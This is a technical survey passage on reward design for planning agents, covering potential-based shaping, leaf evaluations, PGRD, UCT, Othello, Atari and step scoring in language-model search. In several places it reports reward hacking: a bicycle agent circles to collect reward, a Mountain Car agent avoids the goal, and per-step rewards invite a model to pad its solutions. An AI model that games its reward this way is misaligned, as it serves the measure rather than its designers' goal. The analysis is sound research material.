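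Sorg and colleagues did not test a fading bonus in this experiment, and whether it would fail depends on how it fades and how the agent chooses actions. If the bonus stopped entirely, the agent would wander at random again. If it only shrank, it could keep working for a planner that always takes the highest-valued action, since even a tiny difference breaks a tie. It would do little for an agent that chooses with some randomness, like the agents that PGRD trains. In the version described below, a difference of 0.075 in value, such as that between actions last taken 10 and 40 steps ago, makes one action about 1,800 times as likely as the other. If the bonus is 1/(n + 1) and the agent has tried the two actions 1,000 and 1,100 times, their probabilities differ by less than one percent.

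### A weak opponent

The conventional agent in this experiment has no deliberate way of exploring. When its plan reaches no reward, it wanders, which in a maze of dead ends is slower than almost any orderly search.

A designer could supply such a procedure without changing the reward. The agent could break ties in favor of the action it used least recently, or add an estimate of future reward at the last state of each path. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2011) acknowledge in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents* that exact estimates remove the entire loss from limited depth in a planner that examines every path, so no change of reward can do better in that case.

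A weak baseline does not undermine the claim that better rewards exist, but it makes the size of the gain less informative, because the comparison is with random wandering and not with the best agent a designer could build at the same planning depth. The recency bonus has a practical advantage over exact estimates because the designer can write it down without knowing the maze.

In the corridors, the agent can also walk back from any wrong turn. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that rarely recovered from one. These agents, built on the language model Llama 3.1 8B, answered questions by moving from fact to fact through a network. When an agent rated only the next step, it often began with one that scored well but did not lead to the answer. Forcing a correct first step made the short-sighted agents do as well as those that looked ahead. The paper's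 remedy was to have the model simulate several steps before each choice, without changing the reward. A recency bonus speeds up the search of places the agent can revisit, but it cannot undo a wrong first step.

### Learning the reward while foraging

In their paper on PGRD, the method that adjusts a reward while the agent acts, Sorg and colleagues test similar agents in nearly the same world. Moves now fail one time in ten and send the agent in a random direction, and the reward arrives when the agent eats. They also count depth differently, so an agent of depth 0 already compares the immediate rewards of its actions. As a result, depth 6 is enough to reach any worm, and each depth is equivalent to a depth two steps greater in the earlier experiment.

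Every agent started with the objective reward and learned its model as it went along. The model was fairly accurate after about 1,500 steps. Results are averages of 130 runs of 5,000 steps each.

The researchers compared two sets of reward features. One was a table with a separate weight for each of the 324 combinations of observation and action. The other had four features: the objective reward, a constant, a recency bonus for locations and a recency bonus for actions in each location. At every depth below 6, agents that adjusted their reward did significantly better than agents of the same depth that kept the objective reward. Both groups learned the model, so better knowledge of the maze does not explain the difference. At depth 6, adjusting the reward could not help, as before.

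With the table, the agents approached the best possible rate even at depth 0. An agent of that depth takes the action with the highest immediate reward, so a table of rewards can specify a complete policy, one action for each observation. Sorg and colleagues prove that a suitable table can also produce any policy in a planner of unlimited depth. Such a reward compensates for the lack of foresight by storing the route, so it would be useless in a different maze. The result at depth 0 also shows that the earlier finding of no gain at that depth holds only if the planner does not use its reward.

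With the recency features, which had only four weights to learn, agents of depths 3 to 5 came close to the best rate sooner than with the table. Agents of lower depth leveled off below the best rate, and those of depth 0 did poorly. One likely reason is that the bonus for a location is the same for every action the agent can take there, so it influences only a planner that compares the places it could go next. Sorg expected the location bonus to be the useful feature. Under this bonus, walking into a wall earns almost nothing because the agent stays where it is, whereas the earlier bonus rewarded the agent for trying the wall again after a while.

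The agents learned these rewards within a single life, but the researchers chose the learning settings by comparing many runs of 5,000 steps in the same maze. For each depth, they varied the learning rate and a setting that controls how strongly the updates favor recent actions, then reported the best combination.

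## Reward shaping that preserves the optimal policy

A reward meant to help an agent can mislead it. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding toward the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around the starting point and collected the reward on every lap.

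Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give an example with four places in a row and a goal at the right-hand end. Each move earns −1, and reaching the goal earns 100. If the designer adds 3 for each move to the right, a step right and back again earns (−1 + 3) − 1 = 1, so an agent can earn more by going back and forth for long enough than by reaching the goal. If the designer also subtracts 3 for each move to the left, the round trip earns −2, as it did under the original rewards.

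### The theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general method. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds to the reward for each move from s to s′ the amount

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

In Klassen's example γ is 1 and the four places have potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9. Over H steps, the added rewards come to

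$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t\bigl[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\bigr] = \gamma^H\,\Phi(s_H) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The potential of each state between the first and the last is added when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves, so it cancels. If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the term for the last state goes to zero as H grows. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends on where the agent starts and not on what it does. Shaping therefore lowers the return of every policy by Φ(s₀), so the best policy stays the best and every other policy falls short of it by the same amount as before.

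In tasks that end, shaping can change the optimal policy because the last state's potential remains in the total shaping reward. If a pit that ends the task has a potential of 5, the agent gets a reward for falling in. Setting the potential of every end state to zero prevents this. Without discounting, the proof that Klassen presents also assumes that every policy eventually reaches an end state.

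Ng and colleagues proved that this form of added reward is both sufficient and necessary for preserving the optimal policies. It is sufficient because, for any potential, any transition probabilities and any objective reward, the policies that are optimal with shaping are exactly those that are optimal without it. It is necessary in the weaker sense that any other form of added reward will, in some task, make the agent prefer a policy that is not optimal for the designer.

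The proof constructs such a task. If the added reward is not a difference of potentials, two routes from one state to the same end state earn totals of added reward that differ by some amount Δ. The proof then sets the objective reward so that the route with the smaller total is better by Δ/2. The designer prefers that route, but the agent prefers the other one by Δ/2.

In a particular task, many added rewards that are not potential-based also preserve the optimal policy. For example, if every mistake lowers the agent's total reward by at least 1, added rewards whose sum always stays between −0.1 and 0.1 cannot change the best policy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterizes all the changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task. Devidze uses this freedom by having a teacher look for a reward that keeps the optimal policy optimal, is zero in most situations, and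 gives the learner informative feedback. If the designer does not know the task in advance, the only safe changes are adding potential-based rewards and multiplying the whole reward by a positive number.

### Shaping as a choice of initial values

For many learners, shaping does no more than change the values they start with. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two Q-learners that go through the same experiences. One receives the shaping reward. The other does not, but each entry Q(s, a) in its table starts out higher by Φ(s). When the shaped learner moves from s to s′ with reward r, it corrects its entry in proportion to the error

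$$r + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_b Q(s',b) - Q(s,a)$$

As long as the other learner's entries are higher by exactly the potential, its error is

$$r + \gamma \max_b \bigl[Q(s',b) + \Phi(s')\bigr] - \bigl[Q(s,a) + \Phi(s)\bigr]$$

which is the same number. Both tables change by the same amount, so the difference between them never changes. Within a state, the potential raises the values of all actions equally. The two learners therefore behave alike if their choices depend only on differences between values, as they do in the usual methods, including Q-learning's mix of best and random actions. Wiewiora's result extends to Sarsa, the learning method of the bicycle experiments.

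The constant shift in Fish-or-Bait was a simple case of this, because adding c to every reward is the same as shaping with the potential −c/(1 − γ) in every state. Sorg thus compared his free rewards with the best constant potential. A potential that rose along the way to the fish might have helped the conventional agent more, but it would also have encoded information about the route, which the free rewards did not.

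Initial values strongly affect how long learning takes. Wiewiora cites earlier work on tasks with a single goal, where a learner whose initial values are too low may take time exponential in the size of the task to reach the goal even once. With high initial values and deterministic moves, it takes only polynomial time. A badly chosen potential can therefore slow learning enormously without changing the optimal policy. If the learner stores its values in a table, the designer can set the initial values directly instead of using shaping. Shaping is more useful when states are continuous and there is no such table.

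Shaping helps even less when a learner adjusts its policy directly. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, prove that shaping leaves the average update of a standard policy-gradient method unchanged and can make individual updates noisier. A policy-gradient method makes an action more or less likely according to the sum of the rewards that follow it. Shaping subtracts the same amount, Φ(s), from that sum whichever action the agent took in s, so its effect on the update averages to zero. A good potential can reduce the noise, because subtracting an estimate of a state's value is a standard way to make updates less noisy.

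The same arithmetic applies to a language model that solves a problem in several steps. The state is the text so far, and the potential can be an estimate of the chance that this text will lead to a correct answer. If the designer adds the estimate itself as a reward after every step, ten steps at 0.6 earn 6 while three steps at 0.9 earn 2.7, so the model gains by padding its solutions. If the designer adds only the change in the estimate, without discounting and with a potential of zero at the end, the added rewards sum to the same number for every solution to a given problem, so padding no longer increases the total. But if training compares only the total rewards of whole solutions to the same problem, the added rewards make no difference. They can matter when each step receives credit for the rewards that follow it, mainly because they change the noise in the training updates.

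A designer could also credit each step only for its own change in the estimate. This makes the feedback immediate, but the model effectively becomes a one-step agent whose behavior depends entirely on how good the estimate is.

### One step of foresight

Shaping does not change what an ideal agent does, but it can completely change what a short-sighted one does. Let V\*(s) be the optimal value of state s, the expected return from s onward under an optimal policy, and use it as the potential. A planner that considers only the immediate reward then gives action a the value

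$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[R_O + \gamma V^*(s') - V^*(s)\bigr] = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

where Q\*(s, a) is the expected return from taking a and acting optimally afterwards. V\*(s) is the largest of these returns, so the difference is zero for optimal actions and negative for all others. The planner always picks an optimal action.

In a corridor of five cells, entering the fifth cell earns an objective reward of 1 and ends the task. With γ = 0.9, the optimal value is 1 in the fourth cell and is multiplied by 0.9 for each cell further from the goal. In cell 2, a step to the right earns 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0, and a step to the left earns 0.9 × 0.729 − 0.81 = −0.154.

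| Cell | V\* | Shaped reward, left | Shaped reward, right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.729 | −0.073 (into the wall) | 0 |
| 2 | 0.81 | −0.154 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | −0.171 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | −0.19 | 0 |

With only the objective reward, the planner wanders in the first three cells because both actions there have a value of 0. Adding shaping makes it go straight to the goal.

A bad potential has just as much influence. If the designer reverses the four values, with 1 in cell 1 and 0.729 in cell 4, the one-step planner goes left from cells 2 and 3. In cell 1 it keeps walking into the wall, because that gives a reward of −0.1 and a step to the right gives −0.19. It never reaches the goal from there, although without shaping it would eventually have found the goal by wandering. An agent with unlimited foresight would go right under either potential, as the theorem guarantees, but the theorem does not protect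 a bounded agent from a bad potential.

Finding the exact V\* amounts to solving the task, so designers estimate it. Klassen describes two estimates from the experiments of Ng and colleagues. On a grid where moves succeed 80 percent of the time and each step gives a reward of -1, the potential was minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, which is roughly the total reward the agent can expect on the way there. In a version where the agent had to collect numbered flags in order, the potential depended on how many flags were left to collect.

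### Potentials and leaf evaluations

Planners that search several steps ahead have long used a related device. A leaf evaluation L(s) is an estimated value added at the last state of a planning path to stand for the rewards beyond it, as in Shannon's 1950 proposal for computer chess. Sorg and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to shaping with L as the potential. Along any path of H steps,

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t\bigl[R_O(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) + \gamma L(s_{t+1}) - L(s_t)\bigr] = \underbrace{\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t R_O(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) + \gamma^H L(s_H)}_{\text{return with leaf evaluation}} - \; L(s_0)$$

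by the same cancellation as before. All the paths that a planner compares begin in its current state, so L(s₀) is the same for each of them and does not affect their order. An approximate planner could in principle react to such a constant, but the planners that Sorg and colleagues studied do not.

This explains the dead end in the corridor. With the values reversed, the planner in cell 1 uses a misleading estimate to compare the states at the end of its path. If it plans four steps ahead, it finds the actual reward, which is worth 0.9³ = 0.729 after discounting. Staying in cell 1 for four steps is worth only 0.9⁴ = 0.656, so the planner walks to the goal. Deeper planning gives the potential less weight, which limits the damage a bad potential can do.

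A potential cannot express every preference, however. In the proof of Sorg and colleagues, one path leads from s₁ through s₂ to s₃ and another from s₁ through s₄ to s₃, and both have an objective return of zero. With any potential L, both have the shaped return

$$-L(s_1) + \gamma^2 L(s_3)$$

so no potential can make the planner prefer one to the other. A general reward can, because it may assign different amounts to the steps through s₂ and s₄.

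Suppose the route through s₄ runs beside a hazard that the planner tends to overlook. To discourage this route, the designer gives s₄ a potential of −1 and all other states a potential of 0. With γ = 0.9, the agent loses 0.9 on entering s₄ and gains 1 on leaving it. The gain comes one step later, so it is discounted to 0.9 and cancels the loss. The penalty would therefore affect only a plan that ended in s₄. A general reward can penalize entering s₄ without an offsetting gain later.

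A planner limited only in depth does not need this extra freedom, because using V\* as the potential already removes its entire loss. Many practical planners also make errors along the path, for example because they try only a few of each action's possible outcomes. A value at the end of the path is poorly suited to correcting such errors, and Sorg and colleagues found that general rewards did better in these planners.

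But a general reward can become a handicap when the agent improves. If a better planner replaces the old one and can judge the hazard correctly, the penalty for entering s₄ will still keep it out of that state, even when the route through s₄ is better. The potential would not affect the new planner's choice if that planner looks far enough ahead. A designer who uses a general reward therefore has to repeat the search for one whenever the agent improves, or accept the risk that the old reward will hinder it.

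### Potentials that depend on the agent's history

Many exploration bonuses depend on what the agent has already seen, so no potential over the current state can express them. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, let the potential depend on the agent's whole history h. They treat the history as part of the state, which turns learning itself into a Markov decision process, called Bayes-adaptive. A policy in this larger process is a learning algorithm, and the best one is a Bayes-optimal agent, which plans with its prior beliefs and takes into account how future observations will change them. Lidayan and colleagues prove the theorem of Ng and colleagues again at this level. To guarantee that the best learning algorithm remains the best in every such process, the added reward must have the form

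$$F(h_t) = \gamma\,\phi(h_t) - \phi(h_{t-1})$$

and any reward of this form will do.

Lidayan and colleagues tested the theorem on a program that trains other learners. Each learner got ten pulls on two slot-machine arms, one of which paid with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. Early in training, the learners switched arms too much. The researchers set the potential to the number of times a learner had pulled whichever arm paid first. This sped up training, and the program still arrived at the best strategy. When they added the same count directly as a reward, the program settled on learners that stayed with the arm that paid first, even when it was the worse one.

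For a learner in a single task, the question is instead whether it ends up with a good policy once it has finished exploring. To address this, Lidayan and colleagues require a potential that is bounded and never falls during training. Because its total rise is limited, the remaining rises eventually become too small to make a poor policy look much better than the best one. In one test, a learner faced 100 levers, only one of which gave a reward. When the potential was the number of different levers tried so far, the learner tried more levers than an unaided learner and then kept pulling the right one. When it instead received a bonus for varied pulls, it kept switching between the right lever and the others.

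Lidayan and colleagues' larger test used Mountain Car, in which a car in a valley must first back up one slope to gain enough speed to climb the other. The car receives a reward of −1 at every step. When the researchers added a reward for distance from the bottom of the valley, the car learned to avoid the goal and collect this reward. (The height reward in Acrobot appeared to leave a similar loophole.) Using the distance as a potential over the current state prevented this but did not help learning, possibly because the car lost reward each time it rolled back. The car learned to reach the goal sooner when the potential was a smoothed version of the greatest distance reached so far. These results are averages over ten runs in a small environment, and the researchers chose the potential knowing how the car has to move.

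A similar conversion can fix rewards for surprise. An agent that earns reward whenever it fails to predict what comes next may stay in front of a television that changes channels at random. Lidayan and colleagues propose a potential equal to the best accuracy the agent's model has reached so far on a fixed set of transitions. Watching random channels cannot raise that accuracy forever, so the agent eventually stops earning reward for watching.

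Earlier researchers had let potentials change over time. One later method cancels all the added rewards at the last step of each episode. Lidayan and colleagues object that what an agent has learned is still valuable after the episode ends, so a potential that represents information should carry over to the next episode.

A bonus that must run out would not suit the planner in the worm corridors, whose short depth was permanent. Lidayan and colleagues do give one guarantee for agents with limited foresight. If an algorithm maximizes the shaped return over only k steps, it loses at most

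$$2\gamma^k\Bigl(\phi_{\max} + R_{\max}\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\Bigr)$$

compared with the Bayes-optimal agent, where φ_max and R_max are the largest sizes of the potential and the objective reward. With γ = 0.9 and both sizes equal to 1, this is 20 × 0.9^k. No two algorithms can differ by more than 20 in such a task, and the bound falls below 1 only at k = 29. It therefore says almost nothing about the planners that need help most.

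### Checking the reward against the objective

BARFI, a method from Gupta and colleagues, does not require the shaping reward to have a fixed form. A designer supplies a rough additional reward, which may be good or bad advice. BARFI trains the agent on a weighted combination of this advice, the objective reward and a learned term, then adjusts the weights to raise the trained policy's objective return. It also favors rewards that work with a low discount factor, so that the agent gets useful feedback early. Shaping with V\* is the extreme case, since it works even for an agent that looks only one step ahead.

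In a pole-balancing task with a top score of 500, BARFI reached 487 when the advice rewarded the actions of a good policy and 476 when it rewarded those of a bad one. Adding the advice directly to the objective reward gave 499 with the good policy's advice and 9 with the bad policy's. On a small grid, the designer's advice was a bonus of 50 for entering the center, which could lead an agent to return there repeatedly instead of collecting 100 at the goal. BARFI learned to turn this bonus into a penalty.

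Gupta and colleagues also report that shaping scored 9 with the good advice and 500 with the bad. These scores are weak evidence against potentials, because the advice depended on the agent's action and the 1999 theorem covers only potentials that depend on the state alone. If the agent earns a bonus b for each action that matches the advice, the shaped reward for two matching actions in a row is γb − b, which is negative. Shaping therefore discouraged the agent from following the advice, which happened to help when the advice was bad.

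A learned reward can also correct errors in the learning method. Common policy-gradient methods omit a discount that belongs in the exact gradient. Gupta and colleagues prove that a suitable reward and discount factor can compensate for this omission. Potential-based shaping cannot, because it does not change the average update.

According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful applications of reinforcement learning in robotics have used added rewards that can change the optimal policy, while studies of potentials have mostly used grids and other small systems. Engineers who can watch a trained robot may not need a theorem to notice faults such as riding in circles. BARFI likewise depends on measuring the objective return of each trained policy, and it can reject bad advice only where those measurements reveal the harm.

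## Rewards and leaf evaluations in sampled tree search

Adding the exact optimal value V\* at the end of each path makes up for limited depth only if the planner examines every path. In games and other large worlds, planners can examine only a sample of the paths. Sorg and colleagues compared rewards with leaf evaluations in two such planners, and Sorg's thesis adds experiments with the board game Othello.

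### Three planners and their errors

The full search used in the worm corridors errs only by ignoring what happens beyond the planning depth. But it has to consider every possible next state, and the number of these can be very large or infinite.

Sparse Sampling, which Kearns, Mansour and Ng proposed in 1999, draws only C next states for each action from the model and averages over them:

$$\hat{Q}_d(s,a) = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}\bigl[R(s,a,s'_i) + \gamma \max_b \hat{Q}_{d-1}(s'_i,b)\bigr]$$

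With four actions and C = 2, a search of depth 3 has 8³ = 512 paths, regardless of how many states the world contains. But the averages are noisy, and the planner takes the maximum of several of them, which tends to be too high.

Suppose that a state offers four actions and that each earns 1 or 0 with equal probability. The state is worth 0.5. With two draws, the estimate for an action is 0, 0.5 or 1, with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. All four estimates are 0 with probability (1/4)⁴ = 1/256, and none is above 0.5 with probability (3/4)⁴ = 81/256. The highest estimate is therefore 0.5 with probability 80/256 and 1 with probability 175/256, so on average it is

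$$0.5 \times \tfrac{80}{256} + 1 \times \tfrac{175}{256} \approx 0.84$$

The planner overestimates the state's value by 0.34. Suppose that, one step earlier, the agent can either enter this state or take a certain reward of 0.6. The planner samples the step into the state twice, estimates the state's value afresh each time, and averages the two results. It chooses to enter the state about 89 percent of the time, although the certain reward is better. In a deeper tree these errors compound, because each level takes a maximum over estimates that are already too high.

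A Sparse Sampling tree still grows exponentially with depth. UCT, which Kocsis and Szepesvári introduced in 2006, instead simulates N paths of fixed length, one after another, and uses the results of earlier paths to direct later ones. At depth d on a path, it tries each action once and from then on takes the action

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \; Q(s,a,d) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log n(s,d)}{n(s,a,d)}}$$

Here Q(s, a, d) is the average return from depth d onward over the earlier paths that took action a in state s at that depth. The two n's count how many paths reached the state at that depth and how many of them took the action, and c sets how strongly the planner favors actions it has rarely tried. Suppose 18 paths took one action, with an average return of 0.5, and two took another, with an average of 0.3. With c = 1, the scores are 0.91 and 1.52, so the next path takes the second action. The added term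 only affects which paths UCT samples. It is not a reward, because the planner doesn't add it up along a path or use it to choose the agent's real action.

Simulating 100 paths of 15 steps each takes 1,500 steps. A Sparse Sampling tree of that depth, with four actions and C = 2, would have about 35 trillion paths.

UCT's early paths often follow poor actions, and the returns from those paths stay in its averages. Suppose that one action in a state is worth 1 and the other three lead into pits and are worth 0. With c = 1, UCT sends three of its first ten paths into the pits and seven along the good action. It therefore values the state at 0.7, although an agent that gets there can earn 1. UCT would then choose a certain 0.8 elsewhere over this state. Sorg calls this error search-control bias. It lowers the estimates, whereas taking a maximum over noisy numbers raises them. With a suitable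 c, the bias disappears as the number of paths grows, and UCT's values converge to those of the full search. When next states are random, UCT's estimates also contain sampling noise.

### Correcting an error along the path

Suppose the agent in the example returns to the same starting point whether it gambles or takes the certain 0.6. A leaf evaluation then adds the same number to both options, so the planner still prefers the gamble 89 percent of the time. If a general reward gives −0.5 for entering the state with the gambles, the planner's estimate for that option is at most 0.5, so the planner always takes the 0.6.

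A leaf evaluation could help if the gambles ended in states that no other path reaches, because the designer could lower the values of those states. But a deeper search would continue past those states and no longer use their values.

The penalty suits only this planner and this choice. If the certain reward were 0.4, the gamble would be better on average, but the penalty would usually keep the agent from taking it.

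### Learning a reward through a sampled tree

PGRD must compute how a small change in each reward weight would alter the planner's action values. In Sparse Sampling, the reward does not affect which next states the planner draws, so PGRD can treat the tree as fixed in this computation. Sorg and colleagues report that this version, like the original PGRD, converges, generally to a local optimum.

In UCT, the reward affects the values, and the values affect which paths the planner samples next. The UCT version of PGRD ignores this second effect. Suppose that 60 percent of the paths that start with a move up take a certain step immediately afterwards. PGRD calculates that raising the reward for that step by 0.01 raises the value of moving up by 0.6 × γ × 0.01. But the higher reward would also make the planner sample that step more often.

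Sorg justifies the shortcut by noting that the choice of paths stops mattering as their number grows without limit. This is a weak justification for experiments with 100 paths, because the search-control bias that the reward should correct also vanishes as the number of paths grows without limit. A better argument is that the shortcut worked in the experiments.

### The marble maze

Sorg and colleagues first used a maze small enough to solve exactly. The maze is a five-by-five grid with eight pits, and the start and goal are in opposite corners. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and then returns to the start. Falling into a pit also sends it back to the start. In the standard version, each move has a one in five chance of taking the agent sideways instead, to either side with equal probability. Each trial used a new random maze that had a solution, and the agent learned its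 model from experience.

A small sample can misjudge the risk of a sideways slip. An agent that walks past a pit on one side slips into it with probability 0.1. Two draws both miss the pit 81 percent of the time, which makes the step look safe. In the other 19 percent, the planner estimates the risk at 50 percent or more. A leaf evaluation after one step depends only on the cells the agent landed in during the simulation, so it cannot account for a pit that neither draw hit. A reward for the step itself can penalize that move from that cell even when both draws miss the pit.

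Four agents each used a different method to improve on the objective reward. The first used PGRD to learn a general reward, with an entry for every combination of cell, action and next cell. The second used PGRD to learn a leaf evaluation, with an entry for every cell. The third learned its leaf values with Sarsa, which estimates the long-run value of each action from experience without accounting for the planner's errors. The fourth received the exact V\*.

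In Sparse Sampling with C = 2, averaged over 100 trials, the general reward did better than either kind of learned leaf evaluation at every depth from 1 to 4, and the agents came close to optimal behavior. Evaluating leaves with V\* worked better at depth 1 than at depth 3. Deeper search reduces the error from cutting off the search, but V\* already corrects that error, so the extra depth mainly adds noise. Without V\*, agents that planned with the objective reward did slightly better at greater depth.

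PGRD's learned leaf values did worse than Sarsa's, at least over the experiment's 120,000 steps. Both are tables with one number per cell, so PGRD could have represented Sarsa's values and had not found the best leaf evaluation. Leaf evaluations can therefore do better than PGRD's curve shows, and the results from Sarsa and V\* are the stronger comparison.

For UCT, Sorg and colleagues removed the random slips, which left only the cut-off and the search-control bias. They used 100 paths per decision, depths from 1 to 15, and 50 trials. The general reward again led to nearly optimal behavior at every depth. The learned leaf evaluation did better at depth 5 than at depth 15, and at depth 5 it also did better than V\*. So when the planner makes other errors, the best value to place at the end of a path can differ from the state's true value.

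The general reward had many more entries than the leaf evaluation, enough to store a route as well as correct the planner. V\* also contains a full solution of the maze, so stored knowledge alone does not explain the advantage over V\*. But the agents learned a separate reward for each maze, and the experiment does not test whether a reward learned in one maze would work in another.

### Othello

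Othello has an estimated 10²⁸ states, far too many for a table. Two players take turns placing pieces on a 64-square board and flipping any opposing pieces they enclose. Whoever has more pieces at the end wins. Sorg trained a black player against a fixed white player that planned with the objective reward, which was 1 for a black win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. Both players used UCT with 100 paths and the same depth.

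He described the board with 64 features, one per square, equal to 1 for a black piece, −1 for a white piece and 0 for an empty square. With φ(s) for this list and w for a list of 64 weights, the two rewards he compared were

$$R_O + w\cdot\varphi(s') \qquad\text{and}\qquad R_O + w\cdot\varphi(s') - w\cdot\varphi(s)$$

The second reward is potential-based and therefore equivalent to a leaf evaluation. Both rewards have the same number of weights, so neither can store more information. If black takes a corner on the third step of a 16-step path and keeps it, the first reward counts the corner's weight 14 times, while the second counts it once, on the final board.

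Nobody can compute V\* for Othello. As a substitute, Sorg used leaf values that a Sarsa program without any search had learned from a million games against itself. Black players with the objective reward scored about 0.5 per game, as one would expect between equal opponents. The others trained for 50,000 games, with these results:

| Planning depth | General reward against leaf evaluations |
|---|---|
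| 2 | No advantage for the general reward |
| 16 | General reward better than every leaf evaluation |
| 32 | No significant difference from the best leaf evaluation during training |

At depth 2, a path contains too few boards for the two rewards to differ much. Sorg suspects that 100 paths were so few at depth 32 that the search-control bias overwhelmed both rewards. The leaf values that Sarsa learned during play at depth 32 were best after about 15,000 games and then got worse. Sorg attributes the decline to the fact that Sarsa doesn't account for how the planner will use the values. The rewards and leaf values that PGRD tuned through the planner improved steadily.

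The gain at depth 16 may have a simpler explanation than the correction of subtle errors. Sorg cites Allis's (1994) estimate that the game tree has a complexity of 10⁵⁸, which implies about nine possible moves per turn over 60 turns. The first two moves can then lead to about 80 positions, so 100 paths cover little more than two moves well, and most later moves on each path are random. A leaf evaluation at depth 16 therefore scores a board reached after about 14 largely random moves. The general reward also counts the earlier boards, which depend more on the move being considered.

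A designer could also get closer to those earlier boards by reducing the depth. Sorg tested this by playing both kinds of agent against the depth-2 white player. The black player scored about 0.94 with the general reward and depth 16, and 0.88 with self-play leaf values and depth 2. The general reward kept an advantage, but its planner simulated eight times as many moves per decision. The opponent was also weak, because with the objective reward and a depth of 2 it played at random until the last two moves.

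### Bonuses learned from Atari screens

The designer of the Othello players still had to choose the features. Guo, Singh and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning for Reward Design to Improve Monte Carlo Tree Search*, used a neural network to learn them from screen images. The network took in the last four screens of an Atari game and produced a bonus for each action. UCT added this bonus to the objective reward, which was the change in the game score. UCT used the game emulator as its model. For each decision, it sampled 100 paths of 100 frames and chose an action every fourth frame, so each path covered 25 choices.

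PGRD adjusted the network to increase the objective return. The original version's updates were so noisy that the network's weights could diverge. Guo and colleagues reduced the noise by subtracting the running average reward from each reward before the update. They trained the network for at most 5,000 games or a million steps, then fixed it and evaluated it over 20 games.

The bonus raised the average score significantly in 18 of 25 games. It multiplied the score by more than 10 in four games and by 2 to 10 in another seven. Computing the bonus increased the time per decision from 200 to 300 milliseconds. Guo and colleagues therefore ran two more planners without the bonus, one that searched twice as deep and one that sampled twice as many paths. Both needed slightly more time per decision than the planner with the bonus. The table gives average scores for some of the games.

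| Game | Objective reward | Twice the depth | Twice the paths | Learned bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star Gunner | 21,050 | 33,000 | 22,755 | 826,785 |
| Q\*bert | 2,706 | 6,444 | 4,456 | 47,599 |
| Alien | 2,246 | 2,906 | 1,795 | 12,614 |
| Breakout | 48 | 516 | 79 | 746 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 4,928 | 6,259 | 4,967 | 10,312 |
| Space Invaders | 1,488 | 2,154 | 1,516 | 1,824 |
| Asterix | 11,700 | 99,728 | 77,211 | 60,353 |

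The bonus did better than both larger searches in 15 of the 25 games. Across all the games, the median score with the bonus was 26 percent higher than with the better of the two larger searches. In Breakout and Asterix, deeper search alone could produce much of the apparent gain over the original planner.

The examples Guo and colleagues examined suggest how the bonus helped. In Q\*bert, a character hops around a pyramid and can fall off. The fall lasts many steps before the player loses a life, and the score does not change during it. Near the left edge, the network gave a negative bonus for moving left and positive bonuses for the other actions. UCT could in principle have found the danger by sampling enough long paths, but the bonus penalized the dangerous move at the first step.

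The standard errors cover the 20 evaluation games but not differences between training runs, because the researchers evaluated only one trained network per Atari game. They also chose the learning rate by its results on Ms. Pac-Man and Q\*bert, which are both in the final comparison. More importantly, they did not train a network of similar size to evaluate leaves. The experiment shows that a learned bonus can be a better use of time than more search, but not that the bonus is better than learned leaf values.

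### Learned values in later game programs

The best-known game programs later relied on learned leaf values. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind published in 2017, used a neural network with two outputs. One estimated the chance of winning from the position at the end of a path. The other gave a probability for each possible move, which directed the search toward promising moves from the start. These probabilities reduce search-control bias directly, so a changed reward has less to correct. The program still learned only from wins and losses.

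Its training also matched the leaf values more closely to the search. The program used search when it played against itself, and the network learned to predict the results of those games. The self-play values in Sorg's Othello experiment came from games played without search.

### Step scores in language-model search

Language models can search in a similar way when they solve a problem, with each action adding a reasoning step to the text so far. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes some methods that score only finished solutions, others that also score partial ones, and several that combine the two kinds of score. One method, AlphaLLM, uses a weighted sum of an estimate of future success, a score for the step and a score for the outcome.

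A model that scores partial solutions is usually called a "process reward model", but its output is often an estimate of how likely the partial solution is to lead to a correct answer. Such an estimate is a leaf evaluation when the planner uses it at the end of a partial path. If the planner adds up the estimates over all steps, they act as a general reward.

In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) tested several uses of one such scorer with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. They averaged the percentage of correct answers over 23 problem sets.

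| Method | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Best of 8 complete solutions, by final score | 72.7 |
| Best of 8 complete solutions, by sum of step scores | 67.6 |
| Beam search, keeping 4 partial solutions | 71.8–71.9 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2 |
| Best of 6 candidates at each step | 71.6 |
| Best of 20 candidates at each step | 71.2 |
| Always extending the highest-scoring partial solution | 46.0 |

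No tree search did better than writing eight separate solutions and choosing the one with the highest final score, although the tree searches generated considerably more text. The differences between this method and both beam search and Monte Carlo tree search were not statistically significant. Summing the step scores did significantly worse than using the final score, probably in part because a sum of positive scores favors solutions with more steps.

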